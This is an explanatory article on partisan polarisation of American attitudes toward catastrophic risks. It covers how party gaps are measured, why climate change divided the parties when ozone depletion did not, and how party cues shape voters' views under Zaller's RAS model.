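# Partisan polarisation of attitudes toward pandemics, AI and other catastrophic risks

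## What does it mean for a catastrophic risk to divide the parties?

Partisan polarisation over catastrophic risks means that a voter's party predicts how they view a large-scale danger, such as climate change, a pandemic or a hazardous technology. The two main US parties are the Democrats, on the left, and the Republicans, on the right. In March 2025, 78% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of global threats differ by party, age* (2025). That was the widest gap among the five threats in the survey. The parties differed by 26 points on the spread of infectious diseases, and Republicans were more worried than Democrats about terrorism, by 69% to 53%.

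### Which risks count, and why parties begin without a position

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its examples include nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, asteroid or comet impacts, and threats from emerging technologies, a category broad enough to include artificial intelligence (AI). Pollsters seldom use such precise language. Most climate questions are about warming in general, mild or severe, so the answers cover more than the catastrophic risk defined in the statute.

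Few of these dangers start out as party issues. Voters have no experience of a supervolcano, an eruption in any one election term is very unlikely, and a politician who takes a stand on it wins over almost nobody. When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, asked Americans which of five dangers most threatened humanity, an asteroid strike was a low concern among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Even voters who believe in a danger may not consider it when they vote. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

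Congress has treated catastrophic risk in general as a bipartisan subject. LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) records that two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a bill in June 2022 to create a government committee on global catastrophic risk. The bill died in the Senate, but Congress put the definitions above into a larger act that December. Joint sponsorship is weak evidence that voters agree, since hardly any of them had probably yet had a reason to ask what their party thought.

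### Measuring the gap

The basic measure is the *party gap*, the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer to a question. In an invented example, two parties have 100 voters each. In year one, 50 voters in each party worry about some risk. In year two, 70 worry in the first party and 30 in the second. The gap has grown from 0 to 40 points, but the overall share of worried voters is still 50%, so the overall figure alone doesn't show the change.

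The overall spread of opinion has stayed the same too. When a share *p* of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the variance, a standard measure of spread, is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in both years. In year one, all of that variance lies within the parties. In year two, the variance within each party is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the remaining 0.04 lies between them. Even with a 40-point gap, then, 84% of the variance is within the parties, and guessing a voter's opinion from party alone would be wrong 30% of the time.

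These numbers could have come about in two ways. Perhaps 20 voters in the first party began to worry and 20 in the second stopped. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind about the risk, and 20 unworried voters left the first party for the second while 20 worried voters moved the other way. Researchers have to interview the same people twice to find out which happened, because polls of separate samples would show the same totals in both cases.

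Real gaps also grow unevenly, with one party's views shifting more than the other's. In 1998, 56% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told the Chicago Council that large numbers of immigrants and refugees were a critical threat to the country. By 2023 the Republican share had risen to 72% and the Democratic share had fallen to 18%. The gap on climate change was 66 points in 2023 (82% of Democrats, 16% of Republicans). Since 2014 the Democratic share had risen by about 31 points and the Republican share by four, so the gap widened because more Democrats became alarmed.

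Partisan gaps reported by different pollsters are not directly comparable. The Chicago Council's 66-point gap and Pew's 54-point gap come from different years and different wording ("critical" threat versus "major" threat), and Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as its supporters, whereas the Chicago Council keeps independents separate. The form of the question also matters. When respondents had to name the single greatest threat to humanity, 50% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats chose nuclear war. Half of Democrats chose climate change, so their lower figure for nuclear war does not show that they are unconcerned about it.

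### Polarisation, sorting, hostility and conflict

In *Mass Polarization*, Lelkes (2016) identified several claims that people can mean when they call the American public polarised, and tested each separately. Four terms distinguish the main meanings.

*Issue polarisation* is growing distance between the positions of the parties' supporters on one issue. *Party sorting* is a closer match between party and opinion, which can occur while the overall spread of opinion stays the same. Both happened at once in the example of the 200 voters, as they must when the only possible answers are yes and no. On a scale from 0 to 10, either can happen without the other. Suppose that 60% of one party's supporters answer 10 and the rest 0, while 40% of the other party's supporters answer 10 and the rest 0. The party averages are 6 and 4. If everyone in the first party then moves to 6 and everyone in the second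 to 4, sorting has occurred without issue polarisation, because the averages are unchanged but every answer now identifies the voter's party. If the first party later moves to 9 and the second to 1, issue polarisation has occurred without further sorting, because the distance between the parties has grown from 2 to 8 but the match between party and opinion was already perfect.

*Affective polarisation* is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, whatever their positions. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, argued that partisan bias, activism and anger were all increasing in the United States, and that this did not require an equal growth of disagreement on issues. What drove it, on her account, was party identity and its alignment with other political identities. Two groups could hold the same view of asteroid defence and still detest each other. They could also drift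 apart over carbon taxes and remain on good terms, though American examples of that are harder to find. In 2023, according to a Gallup poll that Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views* (2024) cites, 93% of Democrats held an unfavourable view of the Republican Party, against 13% of Republicans. (A view of a party is only a rough stand-in for a view of the neighbours who vote for it.)

*Politicisation* is the process by which an issue becomes a subject of open political conflict, whether or not the conflict follows party lines. For example, a planned data centre can set residents against developers in a town of either party. A party gap can also exist without political conflict. In Pew's 2025 survey, 78% of Americans aged 65 and over called terrorism a major threat, against 42% of those under 30. In a country with only those two age groups, if one party's share of older supporters were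 20 points higher than the other's, age alone would produce a party gap of 0.20 × 36, or about 7 points, even if no politician had mentioned terrorism.

### Four attitudes toward one risk

A headline about a "divided public" can mean that people differ in whether they believe the risk is real, how much they worry about it, which measures they support, or how they feel about the people who raise it.

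Even in the public as a whole, some people believe in a risk without worrying about it. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine ways in which humanity might end. 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end it, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about that. Republicans' views of climate change show a similar gap. Gallup found in 2026 that 28% of Republicans (and 82% of Democrats) think the effects of global warming have already begun. The share of Republicans who worry about climate change "a great deal" fell to 6% in the same year, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). Some of that difference arises because "a great deal" is a strict threshold, but many Republicans evidently accept that warming is under way without worrying much about it.

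Worry can also depend on which party holds the presidency. In 2022, under the Democrat Joe Biden, 62% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans told Pew that the condition of the global economy was a major threat. Two months into Donald Trump's second term, Democrats were 18 points more likely than Republicans to say so. Both groups were judging the same economy, so the change of president is the likelier explanation for the gap. Some of the fear that pollsters record probably reflects people's opinion of whoever is in charge of dealing with the danger.

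The differences are clearest when the same people answer several questions. The table gives answers from 930 registered voters in April 2026, as reported in *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities.

| Share who agree (%) | Liberal Democrats | Moderate or conservative Democrats | Liberal or moderate Republicans | Conservative Republicans |
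|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming should be a high priority for president and Congress | 84 | 70 | 36 | 11 |
| Move the economy to 100% clean energy by 2050 | 93 | 86 | 55 | 31 |
| Regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant | 94 | 91 | 73 | 56 |
| Pay farmers to restore soil so that it stores more carbon | 95 | 94 | 85 | 85 |
| Trust climate scientists on global warming | 93 | 89 | 64 | 44 |

The gap between the outer columns is 73 points on priority and 10 on soil. Conservative Republicans who see no urgency in global warming still back federal money for farmers, presumably for reasons that have little to do with the climate. More surprisingly, over half of them would regulate carbon dioxide. The samples are small, with a margin of error of about 5 points for each party as a whole. The margin on a gap between the parties is therefore √(5² + 5²), or roughly 7 points, and the margin on a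 change in that gap from one such survey to the next is about 10. A reported four-point widening between two polls of this size is little evidence of a real change.

A larger survey from March 2026 shows the same unevenness. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little about climate change, but 54% of Republicans supported American participation in international efforts to address it.

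The fourth attitude is how people feel about those who warn of the risk. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests. That 25-point gap is less than half the gap over whether warming has begun, so a fair number of Republicans must trust scientists in general but reject, or have never taken in, what climate scientists conclude. People who are equally worried can also disagree about who is to blame. In the Chicago Council's 2023 survey, 73% of each party called weakening democracy a critical threat, and the Council guessed that the two sides had different culprits in mind.

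None of the four attitudes is the same as action. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) studied 51,224 people in 60 countries, sorting them by ideology rather than party. In the control group, who saw no climate message, liberals scored 80.7 out of 100 on belief in climate change and conservatives 74.2. Participants could then do a tedious number-checking task, and each page they finished paid for a real tree to be planted, up to eight. Liberals planted 5.02 trees on average and conservatives 5.09, so a gap in belief need not carry over into what people will do themselves. The result does not show that conservatives would accept a carbon tax, because the task took only a few minutes and did not involve government policy, and participants were recruited mostly online or by convenience.

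### The American yardstick

A party gap on any one risk needs to be compared with a baseline, because American partisans now disagree about most things. Pew Research Center's *The Partisan Divide on Political Values Grows Even Wider* provides the longest consistent series. It covers ten questions, on matters such as the size of government, the environment, race and foreign policy, which Pew asked together seven times between 1994 and 2017. The average party gap was 15 points in 1994, 33 in 2015 and 36 in 2017. Pew found an average difference of 14 points between Black and white respondents in 1994, so party then divided Americans on these questions about as much as race did. The average party gap was 39 points in 2019, but Pew calculated it over 30 values, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

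The overlap between the parties shrank accordingly. In 1994, 23% of Republicans were more liberal than the median Democrat; by 2017 only 1% were. However, Pew's scale measures how consistently people give liberal or conservative answers, so consistent voters do not necessarily hold extreme views. On homosexuality and immigration, both parties became more liberal over the period, but the gap widened because Democrats moved further. Most voters have not become ideologues, either. Pew Research Center (2026) sorted the public into nine groups by values instead of party and placed most Americans in a large, mixed centre, though many of them clearly favour one party.

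The 54-point gap over climate change as a threat is well above the 36-point average, while the 26-point gap on infectious disease is below it. The parties differ little over whether some technology will end the human race. YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about this, a 9-point gap that is smaller than even the 1994 average. These comparisons are rough because the averages come from ten questions about political values, not dangers. Gallup's *Partisan Gaps Expand Most on Government Power, Climate* lists global warming among the issues on which the parties have diverged most since 2003, while the gaps on some other issues have changed much less.

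### Two parties or several

A single number can't describe the party gap where there are more than two parties, because the gap may differ from one pair to another. YouGov (2022) asked people in Britain to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Climate change was chosen by 61% of people who had voted Labour in 2019, 54% of Liberal Democrat voters and 30% of Conservative voters, so Labour and Liberal Democrat voters were much closer to each other than to Conservatives. A pandemic was chosen by 30% of both Labour and Conservative voters and 38% of Liberal Democrats, but the sample of about 150 Liberal Democrats was too small to establish that they differed from the others.

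Voters also have more choices when there are more parties. An American who disagrees with the Republicans about climate change has only one other large party to vote for, and voting for that party also means supporting its positions on abortion, taxes and guns. In a multiparty system, a small party can campaign mainly on a single risk while the large parties' positions on it stay similar, and parties that need each other to form a government have a reason not to fight over every disagreement. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) allows comparisons across such systems. It treats polarisation as a property of the relations between groups and estimates ideological and affective polarisation separately for 92 countries.

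American results therefore generalise poorly to other countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, one in five US conservatives called climate change a major threat, the smallest share on the ideological right in any of the 16 high-income countries it compared.

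## Why did climate change divide the American parties when ozone depletion did not?

In 1998, 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, according to Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*. Ten years earlier, the Senate had approved a treaty to protect the ozone layer with no votes against it. Invisible gases cause both ozone depletion and climate change, and governments began negotiating over the two problems within a few years of each other, but only climate change became a lasting dispute between the parties.

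### How ozone became a settled matter

The ozone layer, a region of the stratosphere, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying it. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam because these compounds react with almost nothing near the ground. For the same reason, CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and loses it again to a free oxygen atom (O):

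Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is then free to start again, so a single one can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The producers, of which DuPont was the largest, disputed the theory for about a decade. Many shoppers gave up spray cans anyway, and in 1978 the federal government banned CFCs in most spray cans but not in refrigeration or other uses. Then, in 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s, a loss that nobody had predicted. The following year DuPont and the industry's lobby supported international limits. DuPont had commercial reasons to prefer a treaty. It would also bind foreign competitors, and DuPont, with its large research budget, could expect to sell the replacements.

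Ronald Reagan's Republican administration was divided at first over a treaty to limit CFCs. According to press reports in 1987, his interior secretary, Donald Hodel, recommended hats, sunglasses and sun lotion instead. Reagan sided with the officials who wanted deep cuts. That September, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve production of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. The Senate approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs only after that vote, so the promise cannot explain the result, though the company's earlier acceptance of limits probably helped.

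The consensus on ozone was less secure than the 83–0 vote suggests. Some politicians were willing to make ozone a party issue, but they acted too late. After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 election, House Republicans held a hearing that questioned the science of ozone depletion, and Tom DeLay, the majority whip, introduced a bill to repeal the phase-out of CFCs. The bill did not pass. American production of CFCs ended at the end of 1995, apart from a few exemptions, and by then the main users had switched to other chemicals.

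It is harder to establish whether voters were as united as senators. Guber compares six environmental worries that Gallup asked about in identical words in 1990, 2000 and 2010, but ozone depletion is not one of them.

### Climate change before the split

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988. Guber found that two years later, Democrats, independents and Republicans hardly differed in how much they worried about it or about five other environmental problems, including air pollution and the loss of tropical rainforests. She also summed the six answers into a scale from 0 to 18 and compared conservative Republicans with liberal Democrats of the same age, education, income, race and gender. The predicted difference was 1.0 points in 1990, 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. Politics and the other traits in her model together explained 2% of the variation in worry in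 1990 and 16% in 2010.

Members of Congress had split along party lines on environmental bills since the 1970s, before their voters divided. That early split makes the ozone vote look more unusual. It also means that a division among politicians can last for many years before ordinary supporters adopt it.

*The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) dates the start of organised opposition to climate science to the early 1990s. Conservative foundations and think tanks saw the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro as a threat to free markets. With support from oil and coal companies, the think tanks promoted a few scientists who disputed the mainstream findings. Republican leaders in Congress took up these scientists' claims after the 1994 election. The scientists also got more press coverage than their scientific standing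 warranted, because American reporters liked to present two sides of a story.

The first big decision came with the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which set binding limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. In July of that year, Democratic and Republican senators had joined in resolving, by 95 votes to 0, that the United States should not sign a treaty that exempted developing countries from such limits or seriously harmed the American economy. Bill Clinton's Democratic administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate.

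Guber describes surveys that Jon Krosnick and colleagues conducted before and after the Kyoto conference. The Kyoto debate had barely changed overall public opinion, but there were signs that people were following the leaders they trusted most. A year later, Republicans and Democrats still gave almost identical answers on whether warming had begun. Many fossil-fuel companies, though notably not ExxonMobil, then stopped attacking climate science, and the issue hardly came up in the 2000 presidential election between George W. Bush and Al Gore, Clinton's vice president and the best-known American campaigner on climate change.

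### When the gap opened

McCright and Dunlap studied the following years using ten Gallup surveys of 1,000 to 1,060 adults each, conducted every March from 2001 to 2010. The table shows the shares who said the effects of global warming had already begun. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Year | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60 | 49 | 11 |
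| 2002 | 57 | 47 | 10 |
| 2003 | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| 2004 | 57 | 42 | 15 |
| 2005 | 64 | 41 | 22 |
| 2006 | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| 2007 | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 33 |
| 2009 | 68 | 32 | 36 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |

The national figure gives no hint of this. It was 54% in 2001 and 50% in 2010.

A logistic regression tested whether the gap still widened after allowing for other differences between the parties' supporters. It modelled the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), that a person says warming has begun. Party ran from 1 (Republican) to 5 (Democrat), and the model also included the year, ideology, education, age, race, income and several other traits. The coefficient on party multiplied by year was 0.037, and a positive value means that party matters more as time passes. Republicans and Democrats are four steps apart on the scale, so the gap in log-odds between them grew by 4 × 0.037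 = 0.148 each year, or about 1.33 over the nine years from 2001 to 2010. Since *e* to the power 1.33 is about 3.8, the odds ratio between a Democrat and an otherwise similar Republican almost quadrupled. It roughly doubled on the other three questions, which asked whether people caused the warming, whether respondents worried about it a great deal and whether it would threaten their way of life.

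Gallup interviewed different people each year, so part of the widening may come from Republicans who accepted climate science and stopped calling themselves Republicans.

The table also shows that the two parties moved at different times. From 2001 to 2008 the gap grew by 22 points, and about two-thirds of that came from Democrats becoming more convinced. Between 2008 and 2010 the Democratic share fell by 6 points and the Republican share by 13. The published sample sizes imply about 450 supporters of each party per survey, which gives a margin of error of roughly 7 points on a change in one party's share and 9 on a change in the gap. The Republican fall is therefore probably real. The 7-point widening of the gap over those two years could be noise, but the rise over the whole decade is too large to be noise.

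These dates are evidence against the popular idea that Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* divided the parties. The gap had already more than doubled, from 11 to 25 points, by March 2006, and the film came out that May. The Republican share was 45% before the release, then 46% and 42% in the two surveys after it. If the film had a quick effect, it was more likely on Democrats.

The Republican drop came as Barack Obama, a Democrat, won the presidency and the country went through a deep recession. McCright and Dunlap point to an escalating campaign against climate science and policy in response to Obama's agenda. They also point to the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative movement, during which scepticism about climate change became a test for Republican candidates in 2010. Guber thinks the economy also played some part, because worry about other environmental problems fell in the same years.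 A recession might explain why everyone worried less about the environment, but it doesn't explain well why Republicans became so much less likely to think that warming was already happening.

Later polls show that the gap kept growing for a while and then levelled off. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* gives comparable figures for 2001 and 2026 on whether human pollution is the main cause of warming. The share who said it was rose from 72% to 90% among Democrats and fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans, widening the gap from 20 points to 62. Gallup's 54-point gap in 2026 on whether the effects of warming have begun does not belong in the table because it leaves out independents who lean toward a party, whom McCright and Dunlap seem to have counted.

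Pew Research Center words its question differently and lets people answer that they are not sure or that there is no solid evidence of warming. In its surveys, the gap between the parties on human causes was 46 points in 2016 and 54 in both 2019 and March 2026. From 2016 to 2026, the share of Democrats who attributed warming to human causes rose from 66% to 75%, while the Republican share went from 20% to 21%. The gap in worry has also widened. In Gallup's polls, the share of Democrats who worry a great deal rose from an average of 49% in 2009–2016 to 69% since 2017, while the Republican share fell from 15% to 11%.

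Most of the literature is about why Republicans became sceptical. That focus suits 2008 to 2010, but for most of the rest of the period Democrats' attitudes changed more than Republicans', so a good explanation should cover both parties.

### Denial campaigns, Republican leaders and Democratic messengers

The three main explanations for the split are that industry and conservative organisations manufactured doubt, that Republican voters followed Republican politicians, and that they reacted against Democratic politicians.

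McCright and Dunlap favour the manufactured-doubt account and base part of it on Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008), who studied the links between conservative think tanks and environmental scepticism. There is little doubt that the campaign existed. *Social Bases of Climate Change* (2009) cites earlier work by McCright which found that most contrarian scientists benefited substantially from their ties to fossil-fuel associations and conservative think tanks. Comparative studies also found that American newspapers were more likely than those in other developed countries to present climate science as uncertain. The timing also helps explain why ozone depletion did not divide the parties, since the campaign began only after the Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol.

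It is less clear how the campaign changed voters' minds. It was fully under way by the mid-1990s, but in 1998 Republicans were still as likely as Democrats to say that warming had begun. The gap opened later, after many fossil-fuel companies had pulled back from the campaign. A campaign to spread doubt also doesn't easily explain why Democrats became more convinced while it was going on. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, whose case appears in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, argue that there is little evidence that the misinformation reached or influenced the public directly. They also argue that even mainstream conservative outlets had a mixed record on climate change.

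Think tanks could have influenced voters indirectly, by first persuading Republican politicians and commentators, who then persuaded voters over the following decade. That would fit the delay, and it would mean that the denial campaign helped produce the cues from Republican leaders.

There is good evidence that voters took cues from somebody. Republicans who said they understood global warming very well were less likely than other Republicans to think it had begun, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they doubted it because they knew little about it. In McCright and Dunlap's pooled Gallup data, the figures were 37% and 44%. Among Democrats they were 79% and 62%. College graduates were more likely than non-graduates to think it had begun, by 19 points among Democrats but only 5 among Republicans. Guber found the same pattern for worry in 2010, and graphs by the political scientist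 Michael Tesler in The Monkey Cage's *You Want More Epistemic Closure* (2011) show better-educated liberals and conservatives further apart than less educated ones.

Two things weaken this evidence a little. Krosnick's team had found the reverse around the time of the Kyoto Protocol, with party sorting strongest among people who said they knew little. Understanding is also self-reported, so people who already have firm opinions may claim to understand the subject well.

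*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares climate change with evolution, which many conservatives also reject despite scientific agreement on both. Exposure to the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but did not predict their doubts about evolution, so a general suspicion of science cannot fully explain their views on climate change. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. The United States was also the only country in the data where political interest predicted both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

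That evidence shows that political news mattered, but not which part of it, because an attentive conservative hears Republican senators, think-tank experts and Al Gore alike. On the role of Republican leaders, Tesler's national survey experiment suggests that Americans would be less sceptical of man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, whereas a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not change their views on evolution.

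*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) supports the view that climate scepticism was partly a reaction against Democrats. The study combined nearly 200 opinion polls into an index of climate scepticism, measured quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986 to 2014. It also used computer coding to track news content that might have fed scepticism over the same periods, including messages from each party's politicians. Changes in scepticism, including among Republican voters, were associated with cues from party leaders, above all Democrats. In their essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans heard about the dangers of climate change overwhelmingly from politicians they opposed, and that political leaders can repel their opponents' followers as well as attract their own.

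The design is ingenious but uses little data, with 56 quarters in fourteen years and 29 annual readings from 1986 to 2014. Democrats also talk most about climate change when they are trying to pass a law, which is when industry lobbies hardest and Republican politicians object most loudly, so these influences are hard to separate statistically. To support a causal reading, Merkley and Stecula added an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiment makes it more plausible that such cues can shift opinion, but it can't show how much of the shift from 2001 to 2014 they caused.

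The ozone case is consistent with both cue explanations, so it cannot show which is right. Because Reagan supported the treaty, Republican voters had no sceptical leaders of their own to follow, and the treaty did not look like a Democratic project. However, Gore campaigned on ozone too, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush mocked him as "Ozone Man". Ozone still did not divide the parties as climate change did, so a disliked messenger may do little harm when his opponents have already adopted the policy.

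Party cues explain more of the divide than manufactured doubt does, mainly because they can account for shifts among Democrats as well as Republicans. It remains uncertain how much Republican and Democratic politicians each contributed. The denial campaign probably had its largest effect through its influence on Republican politicians.

### Cost, substitutes, visible harm and the kind of remedy

Perhaps these political explanations are unnecessary, and climate change divided the parties simply because it was the harder problem. Replacing CFCs affected a limited range of products, and refrigerator owners rarely care which gas their refrigerators use. The companies that made CFCs could also make the substitutes. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied more than four-fifths of American energy in the 1990s, and coal companies had nothing comparable to sell in place of coal. This convincingly explains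 why the fossil-fuel industry as a whole fought harder and longer than DuPont.

High costs are a much less convincing explanation of why the parties divided. They create opponents, but the opponents can come from both parties, as they did in the 95–0 vote before Kyoto. The timing also fits poorly. Cutting emissions was expensive in 1990, when the two parties' voters were about equally worried. By 2026 solar and wind power had become far cheaper, but the gap between those voters was over 50 points.

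People may object to an expensive remedy only when a government seriously proposes it. If so, cost could explain the Republican drop after 2008, when Democrats in Congress were working on a national limit on emissions. But it does not explain why the partisan gap tripled from 2001 to 2008, under a president who had rejected Kyoto. Other rich countries also face similar costs without the pattern that Tesler found in the United States.

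The visibility of the evidence does not explain the difference very well either. The Antarctic ozone hole looked striking in satellite images and skin cancer is easy to fear, but no voters lived under the hole. Climate change affected weather that Americans could feel, and they interpreted that weather differently. In February 2010, when two blizzards hit Washington, the family of the Republican senator James Inhofe built an igloo near the Capitol and named it Al Gore's new home. Gallup reports that national worry about warming rose by at least five points in each of three unusually warm winters, so experience has some effect. But Republicans became less likely to believe in warming between 2001 and 2010, even as the scientific evidence for it grew stronger.

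The remedies for ozone depletion and climate change took much the same form, but limits on carbon dioxide affect almost every business and household. McCright and Dunlap argue that a binding climate treaty threatened things that conservatives value, such as free markets and national sovereignty, and so gave them a reason to doubt the science, a response psychologists call solution aversion. But the Montreal Protocol was also a binding treaty. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, a concession similar to the one that senators refused to accept in 1997.

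Comparisons with other kinds of pollution support different explanations. In 2026, 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change and 38% about polluted drinking water (UPI 2026). Clean water also requires regulation, so a dislike of regulation can't explain the difference, but the nearness of the harm might. However, Guber found that between 1990 and 2010 the parties also moved apart on air pollution and toxic waste, which also cause harm close to home. The gap on climate change was wider, but something was dividing the parties on the environment as a whole.

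The reason for the difference may not have been environmental. *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* (Antonio and Brulle, 2011), a comment on McCright and Dunlap's paper, emphasises the link between the climate split and a broader polarisation. The average party gap on Pew's ten political values more than doubled between 1994 and 2017. The decisive vote on ozone came before that period, while climate change came up for decision repeatedly during it. An ozone treaty championed by Obama in 2009 might well have met partisan opposition.

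### What two cases cannot prove

Climate change was more expensive to tackle than ozone depletion, and the products that caused it were harder to replace. It also became a major political issue in a more partisan period, with Democrats as the most prominent advocates of action. Each of these differences would be expected to make climate change more divisive, but two cases are too few to show how much each one contributed. Without the missing polls, we also can't rule out that the parties' voters differed over ozone by more than their senators did.

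The case of acid rain can separate some of these factors. In 1990, large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to cut the power-station emissions that cause it, although the measure was costly and coal interests fought it. A Republican president, George H. W. Bush, had proposed the law. Opposition from a powerful industry was evidently not enough to split the parties at that time.

In 2022 the Senate voted on the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which requires countries to phase down hydrofluorocarbons. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with these chemicals, which spare the ozone layer but trap heat, so the amendment was a climate measure within the ozone treaty. Partisanship was intense, but substitutes were available and American chemical manufacturers supported the amendment. The Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27. Every Democrat who voted supported it, and Republicans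 split 21 to 27. Cheap substitutes and industry support seem to have won over a large minority of Republican senators, but the vote was not unanimous, as it had been in 1988.

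## How do voters come to adopt their party's view of an unfamiliar risk?

Hardly anyone can check for themselves how much ozone a chlorine atom destroys or how fast the planet is warming, so people have to take someone else's word for it. On public questions, many trust the politicians they already support. A *party cue* is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which voters can use in place of detailed knowledge. Cues could explain why the best-educated and most attentive Americans drifted furthest apart on climate change, since they were the most likely to have heard them.

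### Receiving, accepting and sampling

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller set out the Receive-Accept-Sample (RAS) model of how people form opinions from the messages they get from politicians and the media.

To *receive* a message, a person has to come across it and understand it. According to *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005), reception depends on the intensity of the message and the person's general political awareness. A single Senate speech about engineered viruses reaches few people besides political enthusiasts, while a month of headlines about an outbreak reaches nearly everyone.

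To *accept* a message is to store it as a reason for or against something. People tend to resist messages that conflict with their political leanings. According to the teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model*, they do so only if they know enough to notice the conflict. For example, a Republican can dismiss a call to license DNA-synthesis machines as a Democratic idea only if they know that Democrats support it.

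Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that people usually answer a pollster's question by sampling from the ideas that come to mind most easily, rather than by reporting a settled attitude. People hold many ideas about an issue, some of them contradictory, and recent news or the questionnaire itself often affects which ones they think of. In the version of the theory that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches, the answer is an average of the ideas that come to mind.

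The chance that a message changes someone's stock of ideas is therefore

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given receipt).

The table applies this formula to a warning about some new risk, using invented probabilities.

| Voters | Receive | Accept from own party | Accept from other party | Change, own party | Change, other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
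| Moderately attentive | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Inattentive | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

If one party's leaders warn of a risk, 81% of their attentive supporters accept the warning, compared with 9% of the other party's attentive supporters. Among inattentive voters the figures are 12% and 10%, because most never hear the warning and the rest can hardly tell which party it came from. The party gap therefore appears first among attentive voters. Moderately attentive voters are the easiest for the other party to persuade, because they follow enough news to hear its messages but not enough to recognise all of them as the other party's.

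The party gap in a poll can be much wider among attentive voters than among inattentive ones. Suppose one party sends ten alarming messages about a risk and the other sends ten reassuring ones, and each voter answers the pollster from one stored message picked at random. On average, an attentive voter has stored 8.1 messages from their own party and 0.9 from the other, so they give their party's answer about 90% of the time. An inattentive voter has stored 1.2 from their own party and 1.0 from the other, so they give their party's answer about 55% of the time. The party gap would be about 80 points among attentive voters and 9 points among inattentive ones.

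Heavier news coverage alone would not divide inattentive voters much. If it raised their chance of receiving the warning from 0.2 to 0.8, 48% of them in one party and 40% in the other would accept it. The gap would become large only if they also learned which party the warning came from. If they then accepted the warning at the same rates as attentive voters, the shares would be 72% and 8%.

Paying attention to politics doesn't divide voters when the parties agree. If leaders of both parties issue the same warning, an attentive voter of either party has about an 83% chance of accepting it from at least one of them (1 − 0.19 × 0.91), assuming the two messages are independent. Ozone depletion was in roughly this position after Reagan backed the Montreal Protocol.

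### The pattern in surveys

*Policy Polarization among Party Elites and the Significance of Political Awareness* compares the opinions of better- and worse-informed Americans on abortion, race and social welfare over several decades. As the parties' positions became clearer, it was the better informed who brought their views into line with their party's. On AI, too, voters at the ideological extremes seem to have moved first.

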